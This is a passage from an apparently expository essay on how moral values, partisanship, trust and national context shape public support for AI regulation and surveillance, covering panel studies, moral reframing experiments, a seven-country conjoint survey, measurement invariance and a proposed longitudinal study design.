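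The high correlations don't rule out moral disagreement about policy. Almost everyone found certain scenes much worse than others, but two groups can agree on such an ordering and still disagree about how wrong an act is or whether the law should forbid it. Some political differences also remained, especially over loyalty. The scenes were mostly apolitical, which Blumenau and Lauderdale consider an advantage because party allegiance could influence reactions to a politicised issue.

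The results suggest that surveys on AI governance should ask about conduct as well as principles. A survey could describe a company that secretly continues a training run after officials have told it to stop. If liberals and conservatives both condemned the company but differed in how much they said authority matters, their authority scores would be a poor guide to their support for enforcing a licence.

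### Politics before morality

The gap between principles and judgements may arise because people state principles that suit their politics. To test which comes first, researchers question the same people at least twice. They check whether earlier moral scores predict later politics among people who started with the same politics, and whether earlier politics predict later moral scores among people who started with the same moral scores.

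Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) surveyed Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010. They found that participants' moral foundation scores changed substantially between the surveys, and that these changes explained little of the change in political attitudes. They also found little evidence that genes explained differences in the scores.

Haidt, who reviewed an earlier version of the study, objected that the first survey measured each foundation with just two questions, compared with 23 for ideology. He tested these short scales on 28,596 people who had answered a longer questionnaire online. The short scales had an average reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the standard six-question scales, and an average correlation with ideology of 0.29, compared with 0.45.

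The twins' second survey used four questions per foundation, which had a reliability of 0.71 in the same data. If nobody's foundations had changed at all, the correlation between the two surveys would still have been only about

√(0.53 × 0.71) ≈ 0.61.

If ideology had not changed at all, a scale with a reliability of 0.9 each time would have shown a correlation of 0.9. The foundations would have looked much less stable than ideology even if neither had changed. Haidt's figures come from volunteers on a website, so they may not apply exactly to the twins, but the objection seems right. The twin study is only weak evidence that moral concerns are unstable.

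Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) tried to answer this question with three more datasets in *Ideology Justifies Morality*. According to Penn State, these covered more than 1,000 participants in the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians and several hundred Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Political attitudes were again more stable than moral foundations. Penn State reports that ideology was two or three times better at predicting foundations, and that foundations did not predict ideology.

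Hatemi and colleagues found no support for the idea that poor measurement explained the earlier results. In their own summary, they are more cautious than Penn State and claim "some evidence" that politics is the better predictor. Hatemi also warned that prediction over time doesn't prove causation. Something else, such as a change of job or friends, could affect a person's politics first and their answers about morality later.

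Haidt has another reply, which doesn't depend on measurement. He argues that ideology is a public identity, so someone who becomes a little more compassionate after travelling in a poor country won't necessarily change party. That is plausible, but if changes in moral concerns seldom lead to detectable changes in politics, researchers lose one of the most direct ways to show that the concerns have any influence on adults.

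Both views could be partly right. Moral concerns might influence which political side a young person joins, and that side might then influence their answers to moral questions for decades. A panel study of adults over a few years would mostly detect the second process. Blumenau and Lauderdale also cite experimental evidence that people's endorsement of the foundations changes with political framing, as one would expect if the questionnaire partly measures political loyalty.

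AI rules are an unusually good test of whether moral foundations shape policy views, because most people formed their politics before the rules were proposed, and the parties have not yet taken clear sides on many of them. If moral foundations drive opinion, they should already predict support for a compute licence among people who haven't heard their party's position. If politics drives both moral foundations and opinion, the relationship should be weak now and grow as party leaders take positions.

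Political beliefs affect how people respond to the output of AI systems. *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions* (Liu and Moore, 2022) reports two experiments, with 202 and 302 participants, about AI systems that had flagged possible bias, for instance by a loan manager who turned down same-sex couples unusually often. Participants were more willing to have the person investigated when the AI's verdict suited their political beliefs, but they didn't trust the AI more. They seem to have reacted to the issue rather than to AI itself. People might likewise judge identity checks on AI users by whom they expect the checks to catch.

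### What the foundations add to a prediction

A correlation between purity scores and support for a policy is weak evidence of how useful those scores are to a pollster who already knows people's politics, religion and fears. The relevant figure is incremental variance, the extra variance in support that a model explains when researchers add the foundation scores to those other variables.

Climate policy, vaccine rules and pandemic restrictions would be good comparisons for AI regulation because in each case officials respond to a technical risk that most people can't assess for themselves. Estimates are hard to find of how much foundation scores help predict views on these issues when the model also includes ideology, religion and perceived risk. Haidt's claim about purity concerns only ideology, and purity has an obvious role in the issues he discusses, such as abortion and flag burning.

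An example shows how much the choice of controls can matter. Suppose purity correlates at 0.25 with support for a superintelligence ban. In Haidt's online sample it correlated at 0.54 with conservatism, and in the 2023 survey of Americans perceived risk correlated at 0.64 with support for bans. The other two correlations are invented: 0.10 between conservatism and support, and 0.30 between purity and perceived risk. With one control in the model, the variance that purity adds is

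(purity–support − control–support × purity–control)² / (1 − purity–control²),

where each pair of words stands for a correlation. With perceived risk as the control, that is

(0.25 − 0.64 × 0.30)² / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.004.

| Already in the model | Variance that purity adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3% |
| Conservatism | 5.4% |
| Perceived risk | 0.4% |

Purity still predicts support for the ban after controlling for conservatism because, in this example, conservatism hardly predicts support. A researcher who controlled only for conservatism could report that purity matters "beyond ideology", even though it adds almost nothing once answers about risk are included.

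The 0.4% figure is the right one for a pollster who only wants to predict opinions. But it could understate purity's influence, since some people may see superintelligence as dangerous because it feels unnatural to them.

Measurement can also distort the comparison. Many surveys measure ideology with one question. If that question captures a person's politics imperfectly, foundation scores can pick up what it missed and appear to explain more than they do. In *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict*, van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues (2024) note that people sometimes place themselves inaccurately on a left–right scale. When the purity scale includes a question about God's approval, some of its overlap with religion is built in. Researchers should leave that question out if they want to know whether purity explains anything that religion doesn't.

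### Changing the moral argument

If conservatives oppose a policy because its supporters defend it with arguments about care, an argument about loyalty or purity should win some of them over. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this idea, now known as moral reframing. In an experiment published in 2013, presenting pollution as contamination narrowed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. In experiments published in 2015, conservatives became more favourable to universal healthcare after reading an argument based on purity, and to same-sex marriage after reading one based on patriotism. Liberals became more favourable to military spending after reading an argument based on fairness.

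These results support the claim that arguments work better when they fit the audience's values, but they are weaker evidence about where the audience's original opinions came from. A patriotic argument for same-sex marriage may persuade a conservative because it appeals to loyalty, because it suggests that the speaker is a fellow conservative, or because it contains a fact the conservative hadn't considered.

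No published experiment appears to have tested whether moral reframing changes support for AI regulation. The closest experiment measured support for AI itself, and emphasising different moral foundations changed liberals' views but not conservatives'. This is a reason not to assume that Feinberg and Willer's results carry over to AI. Conservatives may have no settled moral objection to AI for reframing to overcome.

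An experiment on compute licensing would have to keep the facts constant. For example, two texts could both state that the licence would stop thieves from obtaining a dangerous model, with one calling this a way to prevent suffering and the other a duty to the country. If one text were instead about protecting children from dangerous models and the other about keeping American technology from foreign enemies, they would describe different benefits. If the second then persuaded more conservatives, the reason might be loyalty, or it might be that conservatives worry more about foreign enemies.

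Researchers should test the effect by foundation score as well as by party. The theory implies that the loyalty text will work best on people who score high on loyalty, including liberals. If it works equally well on conservatives with high and low loyalty scores, party identity is the more likely explanation.

Moral arguments can have side effects. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018), a review that Feinberg co-wrote, discusses political polarisation and the rejection of science and technology as two harms of moral conviction. A campaign that presents compute licensing as a defence against something unnatural might gain supporters who later reject every training run the regulator approves.

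### Rival accounts of the same licence

Several other theories could explain a correlation between moral scores and support for AI rules. One is morality as cooperation, which holds that moral values are solutions to recurring problems of living together. Van Leeuwen and colleagues list seven: love of family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. People who expect to benefit from a kind of cooperation should both value it morally and support policies that promote it, so the expected benefit would be a common cause of their moral values and their political views.

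Under harm-based theories, all moral judgement comes from perceived harm. *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes research suggesting that liberals and conservatives share a concern with harm but make different assumptions about who is vulnerable to it. *Social Justice and Social Order* (Janoff-Bulman and Carnes, 2016) reports that liberals and conservatives both endorsed group-focused moralities, with liberals favouring social justice and conservatives social order, while libertarians endorsed neither.

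None of these theories was developed to explain views of AI licences, so the predictions below are inferences.

| Account | Who should support a compute licence | A result that would favour this account |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | People who think the licence serves a concern they hold strongly | Foundation scores predict support, in a direction that depends on what people think the licence does |
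| Morality as cooperation | People who value deference or fairness, unless they value property rights more | Valuing property rights predicts opposition even among people with the same foundation scores |
| Harm-based theories | People who see the public as the likely victim, rather than patients waiting for medicines or small firms | Foundation scores add nothing once researchers know whom people expect to be harmed |
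| Social justice and social order | People on the left who want powerful firms restrained, and people on the right who want disorder prevented | Both groups support the licence for different reasons, and libertarians oppose it |
| Politics first | People whose party favours it | Support changes after party leaders take a position, and moral scores then move to match |

Morality as cooperation differs most usefully from moral foundations theory by including property rights. People may object that a compute licence stops a company from using its own chips as it likes, and the standard moral foundations questionnaire has no scale for that objection. But there is little evidence linking morality as cooperation to political views. van Leeuwen and colleagues tested it on 518 Americans, 552 Danes, 353 Dutch people and 1,337 Reddit users, and only deference was consistently related to conservatism.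 They found some support for separating family values from group loyalty and reciprocity from fairness, but most of their other hypotheses failed. They attribute this largely to poor model fit and to errors in measuring political views.

Harm-based theories fit the existing AI surveys best, since perceived risk is by far the strongest known predictor of support for slowing or banning AI. But moral foundations theory would also predict a strong relationship with risk, because people who score high on care respond to danger. The two accounts differ over people who think AI is harmless and object to it anyway. If someone calls an AI companion wrong but can't name a victim, a harm theorist may reply that the person senses a harm they can't describe. That could be true, but without a separate way to detect such a feeling, almost no answer could count against the harm-based theory.

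The panel studies give some support to politics-first accounts, but these accounts don't easily explain why Democrats and Republicans supported required safety tests for AI equally in June 2026 polling. If people took their opinions mainly from party leaders, those leaders must have either agreed or said very little. Partisanship may begin to explain support for these rules only after Congress has fought over them.

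### A study that could settle it

The best study for AI governance would follow the same people over time, measure the rival explanations together and include experiments. It should start before the parties take firm positions, which could happen in 2027 if the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act reintroduce it that year.

Researchers could randomly sample 7,500 American adults and question them three times over two years. The sample needs to be this large to detect differences in how people respond to moral arguments. Suppose answers run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a loyalty text raises support by 3 points among people with average loyalty scores and by 5 points among those one standard deviation higher. Detecting that 2-point difference four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, takes about 3,100 people, half of whom read the loyalty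 text and half a plain description of the licence. Adding a third group of the same size to read a care text would bring the total to about 4,700, and starting with 7,500 would leave enough people if one-third dropped out. Detecting the 0.4% that purity added in the earlier example would take only about 1,250 people.

The first survey would measure moral concerns before mentioning AI. It would include the newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, pairs of concrete scenes, a liberty scale and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire. It would also ask about party, religion, cultural worldview and general trust in government, and use several questions to measure ideology.

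In the second survey, respondents would rate a compute licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, inspections of AI companies, identity checks on people who rent chips, AI-assisted surveillance of the public, and a ban on superintelligence. They would also say how likely and serious they think AI's harms are, who would suffer them, and what each measure would achieve.

The researchers would then compare how well the models predict the answers of people whose data were not used to build them, because adding predictors never worsens a model's fit to its own data, even if the predictors are worthless.

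| Model | Predictors |
|---|---|
| A | Demographics, ideology, party, religion and cultural worldview |
| B | Model A plus perceived risk and trust |
| C | Model B plus moral foundations, including liberty |
| D | Model C plus interactions between each foundation and beliefs about what the measure does |
| E | Model B plus the values from morality as cooperation |
| F | Model B plus beliefs about who would be harmed |

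If D clearly outperforms B, E and F, the foundations contain information about policy views that the rivals lack. If C and D do no better than B, the foundations could still have affected policy views through perceived risk. The researchers would then check whether foundation scores from the first survey predict increases in perceived risk between the second and third. They should decide in advance how large an improvement counts as clear, perhaps one percentage point of variance, since a sample this large could make a trivial improvement statistically significant.

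The third survey would include two experiments. In one, researchers would randomly assign respondents to read the care text, the loyalty text or a plain description of the licence before rating the licence again. In the other, they would tell some respondents that Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, tell others that Steve Bannon had called for one, and name no one to the rest. Both statements are true, so the experiment wouldn't deceive anyone.

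Everyone would then retake part of the foundations questionnaire. If hearing about Sanders or Bannon changed people's moral scores as well as their view of the ban, this would be direct evidence that politics shapes the answers researchers use to infer moral foundations. If only the loyalty text changed opinions, and mainly among people who had scored high on loyalty two years earlier, it would be hard to argue that the foundations merely accompany policy views.

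## Whether the patterns hold in other countries and under other governments

Much of the research on values and AI rules is American. A trait that predicts opinion in the United States may not predict it in China, and may stop predicting it in the United States when a new president takes office. Cross-national surveys can test whether a pattern holds in other countries if their questions mean the same thing in each one. Testing whether it holds under a new president requires polls from before and after the change.

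### Safety, government and borders in seven countries

In December 2025 the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran the conjoint experiment described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The polling company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from its online panels, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare.

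The proposals varied in their purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), in who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms) and in whether the rules would be national or international. No proposal mentioned a licence, an inspection or an identity check, so the answers show what people want AI rules to achieve and who they think should write them.

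Across the seven countries, participants chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also favored government over companies and international rules over national ones, each by about 3 points.

The 12-point gap understates how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57% the gap must have been roughly

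12.5 / 0.57 ≈ 22 points,

which means that safety won about 61% of the time and innovation about 39%.

The table gives the differences for each country in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the second option. Sampling error could explain the figures in parentheses.

| Country | "AI requires regulation" (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
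|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0, just short of significance | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | 5.59 | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

On average, people in all seven countries agree that AI requires regulation, but they disagree about what kind. Chinese respondents were the most likely to support regulation and the least concerned that it should put safety first. They cared much more about who would write the rules. Chinese and British answers to the general question were nearly identical, so a poll that asked only that question would miss these differences.

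Lundgren and Tallberg offer explanations for these differences. People in China and India may give more weight to economic growth. People may be more open to companies governing a complex technology where the state seems poorly equipped to do it, as perhaps in Brazil and South Africa. The United States and China lead in AI, so their citizens have less reason to want shared rules. These explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to separate them. China, for example, is a closed autocracy, a leading AI power and a middle-income economy, and its public is unusually optimistic about AI. Any of these could explain the public's weak preference for safety.

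Careless answers explain part of the pattern in India. Only 47% of Indian participants passed an attention check, compared with 61% overall, and random answers shrink every gap towards zero. In China, 69% passed and the preference for government was strong, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the pattern there.

The policing questions come closest to surveillance, since their introduction mentioned facial recognition in public spaces and tools that predict crime. Respondents favored safety over innovation by 11.8 points and government over companies by 4.6. But someone can welcome facial recognition and still want it tightly regulated, so these figures don't measure acceptance of police surveillance.

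### Risk, ideology and trust outside the United States

In the 2023 American survey, perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans. In the seven-country data, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and agreeing that it requires regulation was only 0.11, which means the two shared about 1% of their variance.

The contrast has several causes. The American researchers averaged multiple questions, while the new figure comes from two single questions. The new figure also pools countries, and China combines the most optimistic view of AI with the highest support for regulation, which pulls the correlation down. The relationship also isn't linear. With country and other characteristics held fixed, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, while people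 who saw it as neither scored 0.21 points lower than the optimists. Some of this last group probably had no view on either question.

The outcome a study measures also matters. Slowing or banning AI appeals mainly to people who think it is dangerous, but enthusiasts can also want regulation, to make AI more reliable or more widely trusted. In the experiment, people who saw more risk did have a stronger preference for safety over innovation. As in the German survey, perceived risk seems to predict the kind of rule people want better than it predicts support for regulation in general.

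Left–right ideology didn't predict general support for regulation, and it hardly affected the design people preferred. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favour government over companies more strongly, but found only limited support for this. This is surprising because their three measures of ideology are closely related to that choice: whether incomes should be more equal, whether business should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments should provide for people.

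All three questions are about economics, though, and none covers tradition, religion, obedience, crime or patriotism. A devout nationalist who favours public ownership would count as left-wing. The result therefore doesn't test moral foundations theory, in which much of the difference between left and right lies in loyalty, authority and purity. It counts against the narrower idea that people base their views on AI rules on their views on markets.

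Trust in government was unrelated to general support for regulation, but people with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government rules to company rules. Even people with high confidence in technology companies slightly preferred government rules.

Social position made a larger difference than ideology. Among the 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker and the preference for government was 8.6 points stronger than among the 6,446 who had none of these. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If it holds, officials who judge public opinion by the people they meet will underestimate how much others want safety put first.

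These comparisons of risk, ideology and trust all pool the seven countries. They show that the relationships aren't confined to Americans, but not that each one holds in every country. The pooled result for trust could be the same even if trust mattered a great deal in Germany and not at all in India.

### Surveillance across many countries

Research on surveillance covers more countries, although it concerns surveillance of the public, not of AI companies. The World Values Survey asks whether the government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas, monitor emails and other information on the internet, and collect information about anyone without their knowledge. *Attitudes Towards Science, Technology, and Surveillance in 49 Countries* gives the wording.

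Jin, Guo and Lu (2024), in *Comparing public support for digital surveillance policies in 50 countries*, used this survey to study 75,721 people. They compared cultural, institutional and informational explanations for support. Cultural factors had consistent effects for both video and internet surveillance, whether political trust was high or low. The effects of institutional factors varied with political trust, and those of informational factors differed between the two kinds of surveillance.

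This is the best evidence that values have some influence on acceptance almost everywhere. But a consistent effect can still be small, and cultural factors in a study of this kind differ from scores on a moral foundations questionnaire.

In two European projects, the features of a surveillance policy affected public support in several countries. In experiments in four countries, Ziller and Helbling (2021), in *Public Support for State Surveillance*, found that people were willing to approve far-reaching systems with facial recognition and motion detection, and more willing when the measures were targeted. That fits the American study of phone tracking, in which most people accepted tracking a likely criminal but not a crowd. In *What's in it for us?*, Degli Esposti, Ball and Dibb studied attitudes in nine EU countries to smart cameras, phone tracking and deep packet inspection, which examines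 the contents of internet traffic. Support depended on how the data would be used and on what people thought of the security agency using them.

Privacy concern predicts acceptance of surveillance less consistently across countries. Thompson, McGill and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural factors and the role of privacy concerns in acceptance of government surveillance*, surveyed 242 residents of Australia and Sri Lanka. Australians who worried more about the collection of their data accepted less surveillance, but among Sri Lankans this worry made no clear difference. Worry about later uses of the data didn't predict acceptance in either country.

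The sample is small, and a relationship can be significant in one group but not in another even when the two groups do not differ. But collectivism and acceptance of unequal power also affected how strongly privacy concern was related to acceptance of surveillance, which makes a cultural explanation more credible. If attitudes to population surveillance carry over to the monitoring of AI users, adding privacy safeguards to identity checks on those users might gain a government more support in Australia than in Sri Lanka.

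### When national security is the reason

Governments commonly defend surveillance as a matter of national security. Two questions that the International Social Survey Programme asked between 2015 and 2018 give a rough idea of which countries' publics accept that defense. The first was whether the government should have the right to monitor emails and other information exchanged on the internet. The second was about collecting information on anyone in the country without their knowledge, and it was introduced with the statement that some people think governments should have the right to take certain measures "in the name of national security".

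Among 22,443 people in 29 countries, 33% were more supportive when the question mentioned security, 20% were less supportive and 47% gave the same answer to both questions. Average acceptance was therefore higher for the question that mentioned security.

Mentioning national security in the question raised acceptance more in countries that experts rated as more liberal and democratic, based on their elections, courts, legislatures and civil liberties. It raised acceptance considerably in Sweden and Norway, but lowered average acceptance in Hungary, India and Turkey.

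One explanation is that people associate "national security" with different things under different governments. In a liberal democracy such as Norway, they may think of terrorists or a foreign army and want protection, while in a more authoritarian country such as Turkey, they may think of the police watching the opposition and fear the state.

The two questions differ in more than the justification, though, since one is about reading emails and the other about collecting information. Scandinavian governments have long kept detailed registers of their populations, so collecting information on everyone may sound ordinary in Norway and sinister in Hungary even without any mention of security. A proper test would use the same measure in both questions and mention security to only a random half of respondents.

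Neither people who had voted for the governing party nor supporters of right-wing parties responded more strongly to the security wording than other people did. These traits can still be related to how much surveillance people accept overall.

This is a reason to be cautious about applying the American research on threat and authoritarianism to other countries. Whether people feel safer or more threatened when a government talks about security depends partly on the government. Presenting user monitoring as a defence against terrorists might likewise raise support for it in Germany and lower it in Hungary, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI rules.

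### Distrust of the watcher under different regimes

Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, ran survey experiments in Russia, Turkey, Germany, Estonia and the United States. Making people aware that the government might misuse digital tools reduced their support for those tools under every type of regime studied, including authoritarian ones. Earlier research had found the same effect in China.

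Two more recent experiments in China, with over 2,000 respondents, tested support for four increasingly intrusive measures: cameras in public areas, cameras in residential communities, tracking of phone locations and monitoring of phone use. Support fell when people learned that the state intended to monitor the whole population and to repress particular targets, and it fell most for the more intrusive measures.

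Information about misuse lowers support for surveillance in both democracies and autocracies, while the security argument seems to raise it mainly in democracies. Distrust of whoever runs the surveillance therefore seems to affect support more widely than the security argument does. High average support in an authoritarian country may partly reflect how little people there have heard about misuse.

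Karpa and Rochlitz point out that even firmly established autocracies need public support to make digital systems work. A state can order a company to install monitoring software, but a system that depends on people registering, reporting or carrying a phone works badly if they avoid it.

Trust can also change which traits predict acceptance. Suppose almost everyone in one country thinks the police are honest, so people who value order support cameras. In another country, half the population thinks the police take bribes, and someone who values order may oppose cameras because they would give corrupt officers more power. Valuing order would predict acceptance well in the first country and poorly in the second, even if the value were distributed the same way in both. This may partly explain why institutional explanations changed with political trust in the 50-country study.

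### When an honest answer might be risky

People in China or Russia who are asked about government surveillance may wonder whether the government will see their answers. Some will refuse to take part, and others will say what seems safe. Researchers often use anonymous online surveys in China for this reason, but these only help if respondents believe they are anonymous. The problem is worse for surveillance than for most topics, since the people most worried about being watched are the least likely to say so.

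Respondents' caution can distort correlations as well as averages. If some people claim both to trust the government and to accept surveillance because they are afraid, the two answers will be correlated even if trust and acceptance are unrelated in people's private opinions. A strong correlation between them in an autocracy could therefore partly reflect fear.

A list experiment can reveal some of the opinions people hide. Researchers show a random half of participants four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as that the government should be free to read people's messages. Participants say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.6, about 50% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If 80% agree when asked directly, around 30% of the public may be hiding their opinion.

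The method is imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each half has 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Using it to test whether moral foundations predict private acceptance would take a very large sample.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked direct questions, and respondents' caution probably affected some of their Chinese results more than others. Preferring innovation to safety carries no obvious risk, so the weak preference for safety is fairly credible. Choosing technology companies over the government could feel less safe, so some of the 10.5-point preference for government may reflect caution, though it could equally reflect real confidence in the state.

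Experiments on misuse have some protection against this problem. If everyone overstates their support by the same amount, the overstatement cancels when researchers compare randomly assigned groups. But reading a text about repression might frighten people into overstating their support more. The true fall in support in Russia and China could therefore be larger than the experiments suggest.

Chinese respondents also rated all the proposals in the seven-country experiment higher than people in the other countries did. They may have done so out of fear, politeness or a habit of giving high ratings. Forced choices avoid this problem because respondents must choose one proposal over the other.

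### Whether a questionnaire means the same thing abroad

Comparing moral foundations across countries requires measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each country. Without it, a difference in scores may come from the questions rather than from people's moral views.

One statement in the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire says that the human body should be treated like a temple. Suppose that people in three countries answer it on a scale from 1 to 5 according to these invented formulas, where "concern" is how much they really care about purity:

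| Country | How people answer | Answer of someone with a concern of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 + 0.6 × concern | 2.7 |
| B, where the phrase is a familiar religious saying | 2.3 + 0.6 × concern | 3.5 |
| C, where the phrase sounds odd | 1.5 + 0.1 × concern | 1.7 |

The three people care equally about purity but give different answers. Everyone's answer in country B is 0.8 points higher than it would be in A, so comparing the two countries' averages would be a mistake. Researchers could still compare how concern about purity relates to other opinions in A and B, because each extra unit of concern changes the answer by the same amount in both countries. They couldn't do this in C, where the answer hardly reflects concern about purity. Even if that concern strongly increased support for a superintelligence ban in C, researchers would find almost no relationship between the two in a survey.

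Statisticians test in stages whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in every country, a property called measurement invariance. They check first that the questions form the same groups in each country, then that each question reflects its moral foundation equally strongly, and finally that people with the same level of concern give the same answers wherever they live. Researchers need the second stage to hold before they compare correlations across countries, and the third before they compare averages.

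The original questionnaire did badly in one demanding test. In 2012 researchers gave the 20-question version to students in 27 countries, divided into three sets of nine. The five-foundation model failed in all nine countries of the first set, which included the United States. In each country it implied a correlation of more than 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that the questions don't measure the foundations separately. When the researchers pooled the data from the nine countries, only 10 of the 20 questions were most strongly associated with the foundation they were written to measure.

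A regrouped version of the model worked in six of the nine countries in the second group, but in only two of those in the third. Even in those six, people with the same level of concern did not give the same answers. Adding the assumption that they did lowered a standard measure of fit from 0.87 to 0.62, and a good model should reach about 0.95.

*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reaches a more favourable conclusion from the short questionnaire in 30 societies. It reports that five separate moralities appear across cultures, but that the questions reflect them to different degrees in WEIRD countries and elsewhere. Even if the paper is right, a weaker correlation between authority and acceptance of surveillance in Kenya than in Canada could still come from the questions rather than from a real difference between the countries.

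The newer questionnaire does better. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* reports a test of it on 3,902 people in 19 populations, using a method that allows up to 25% of the values it estimates to differ between countries. The table shows how many of the questions' starting points (the 1.5 and 2.3 in the invented example) differed.

| Foundation | Out of line |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
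| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

Care and authority can be compared across these populations with some confidence. Loyalty barely meets the limit for comparability, and purity fails, with the statement about the body as a temple contributing most to the problem. Purity also showed the largest difference between populations, with people further from American culture scoring much higher. Average purity was 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland. Some of that gap is surely real, but its size is uncertain because the purity scale is the least comparable.

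*Morality beyond the WEIRD* also raises doubts about the division between individualizing and binding foundations. In American data, care and equality formed one group and the other four foundations formed another. Only three of the 19 populations showed two groups, and in one of them, Peru, equality was grouped with purity. In the other 16, all six foundations formed a single group. So a prediction that "people with individualizing values will support AI licences" may have no clear meaning in most of the countries studied.

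The same is true, to a lesser extent, of predictions that depend on separating equality from proportionality. The two were unrelated in Belgium (a correlation of −0.04) but moderately correlated in the United Arab Emirates (0.47). Where they are correlated, it is harder to tell whether people want heavier duties for large AI companies because of the power those companies have or the danger they create.

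Of the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, only South Africa is among the 19 populations. Before testing whether authority predicts support for AI rules in China, India or Brazil, researchers would have to show that the questions measure it properly there. Ideology questions raise a similar problem, because supporting public ownership means agreeing with the established order in China but challenging it in the United States.

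### When another party takes office

Countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of who governs. A change of government within one country comes closer, because the population, its culture and most of its laws stay much the same.

The best-known example is surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In January 2006, under George W. Bush, 75% of Republicans and about 37% of Democrats said it was acceptable for the agency to listen to the calls and read the emails of terrorism suspects without court approval. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center it was acceptable for the agency to track the calls of millions of Americans under secret court orders.

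Democrats became more accepting by about 27 points between the two questions, and Republicans less accepting by 23. The questions were worded differently and concerned different programmes, the first covering the content of suspects' communications and the second covering call records from almost everyone. However, a change of wording would most naturally move both parties in the same direction.

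A simple calculation separates a stable difference between the parties from the effect of having one's own party in office. In 2006 the Republican lead was 38 points. If the two influences add together, that lead was the stable difference plus the office effect. In 2013 the lead was −12 points, which was the stable difference minus the office effect. So

stable difference = (38 − 12) / 2 = 13 points

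office effect = (38 + 12) / 2 = 25 points.

On these assumptions, Republicans were 13 points more accepting of surveillance whoever was president, and control of the White House made a difference of about twice that. The figures are rough because the calculation assumes that everything else that happened in those seven years affected both parties equally, and because some people will have changed party. But the gap between the parties reversed, which a stable disposition alone would not explain.

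Trust in government is a likely mechanism, since Americans generally trust the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency. Liu, Lee and Yao suggested a similar explanation for why conservatives in their survey were less accepting of government surveillance.

A stable disposition could still matter if its effect depends on who is in power. Suppose people who value authority respect only leaders they see as legitimate, so they rate a surveillance law 8 out of 10 when their own party governs and 4 when the other party does. Everyone else rates it 6 regardless. If the people who value authority are divided equally between two parties, they would also average 6. A survey in any single year would then find no correlation between valuing authority and supporting the law, even though only people who value authority change their ratings when the other party takes power.

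This version of the theory predicts that after a change of government, people with high authority scores will change their views more than people with low scores. If everyone changes by the same amount, party loyalty is enough to explain the reversal. The researchers would have to measure authority before the election. The panel studies on moral foundations make it plausible that people value authority more once their own side is in charge. If they do, scores taken afterwards would be partly a result of the change they are supposed to explain.

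Opinion on AI rules may already show a similar effect. In spring 2021, a few months after Joe Biden became president, conservatives supported government regulation of AI less than liberals did. By June 2026, under Donald Trump, Republicans and Democrats supported required safety tests equally. This is only weak evidence of an office effect, because greater familiarity with AI or the difference between "regulation" and "safety tests" could also explain the pattern.

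If support depends on who holds office, the effect should be larger for some measures than for others. A compute licence gives officials discretion over who may train a model, and people will judge that power partly by who holds it. A bill that let the head of a department redefine which systems need permission would increase that discretion. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP written into law leaves the president less discretion, and testing by an independent body leaves even less. Support for population surveillance should depend most on who holds office, because the government could use surveillance against its opponents.

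If the American presidency changes party in January 2029, a survey that asked the same people about the same licence in autumn 2028 and again the following spring could directly measure how much their support depends on who holds office. It should include at least one measure that no official controls, such as a right to sue AI companies. If Democrats and Republicans swap positions on the licence but not on the right to sue, then people are judging the government more than the rule.
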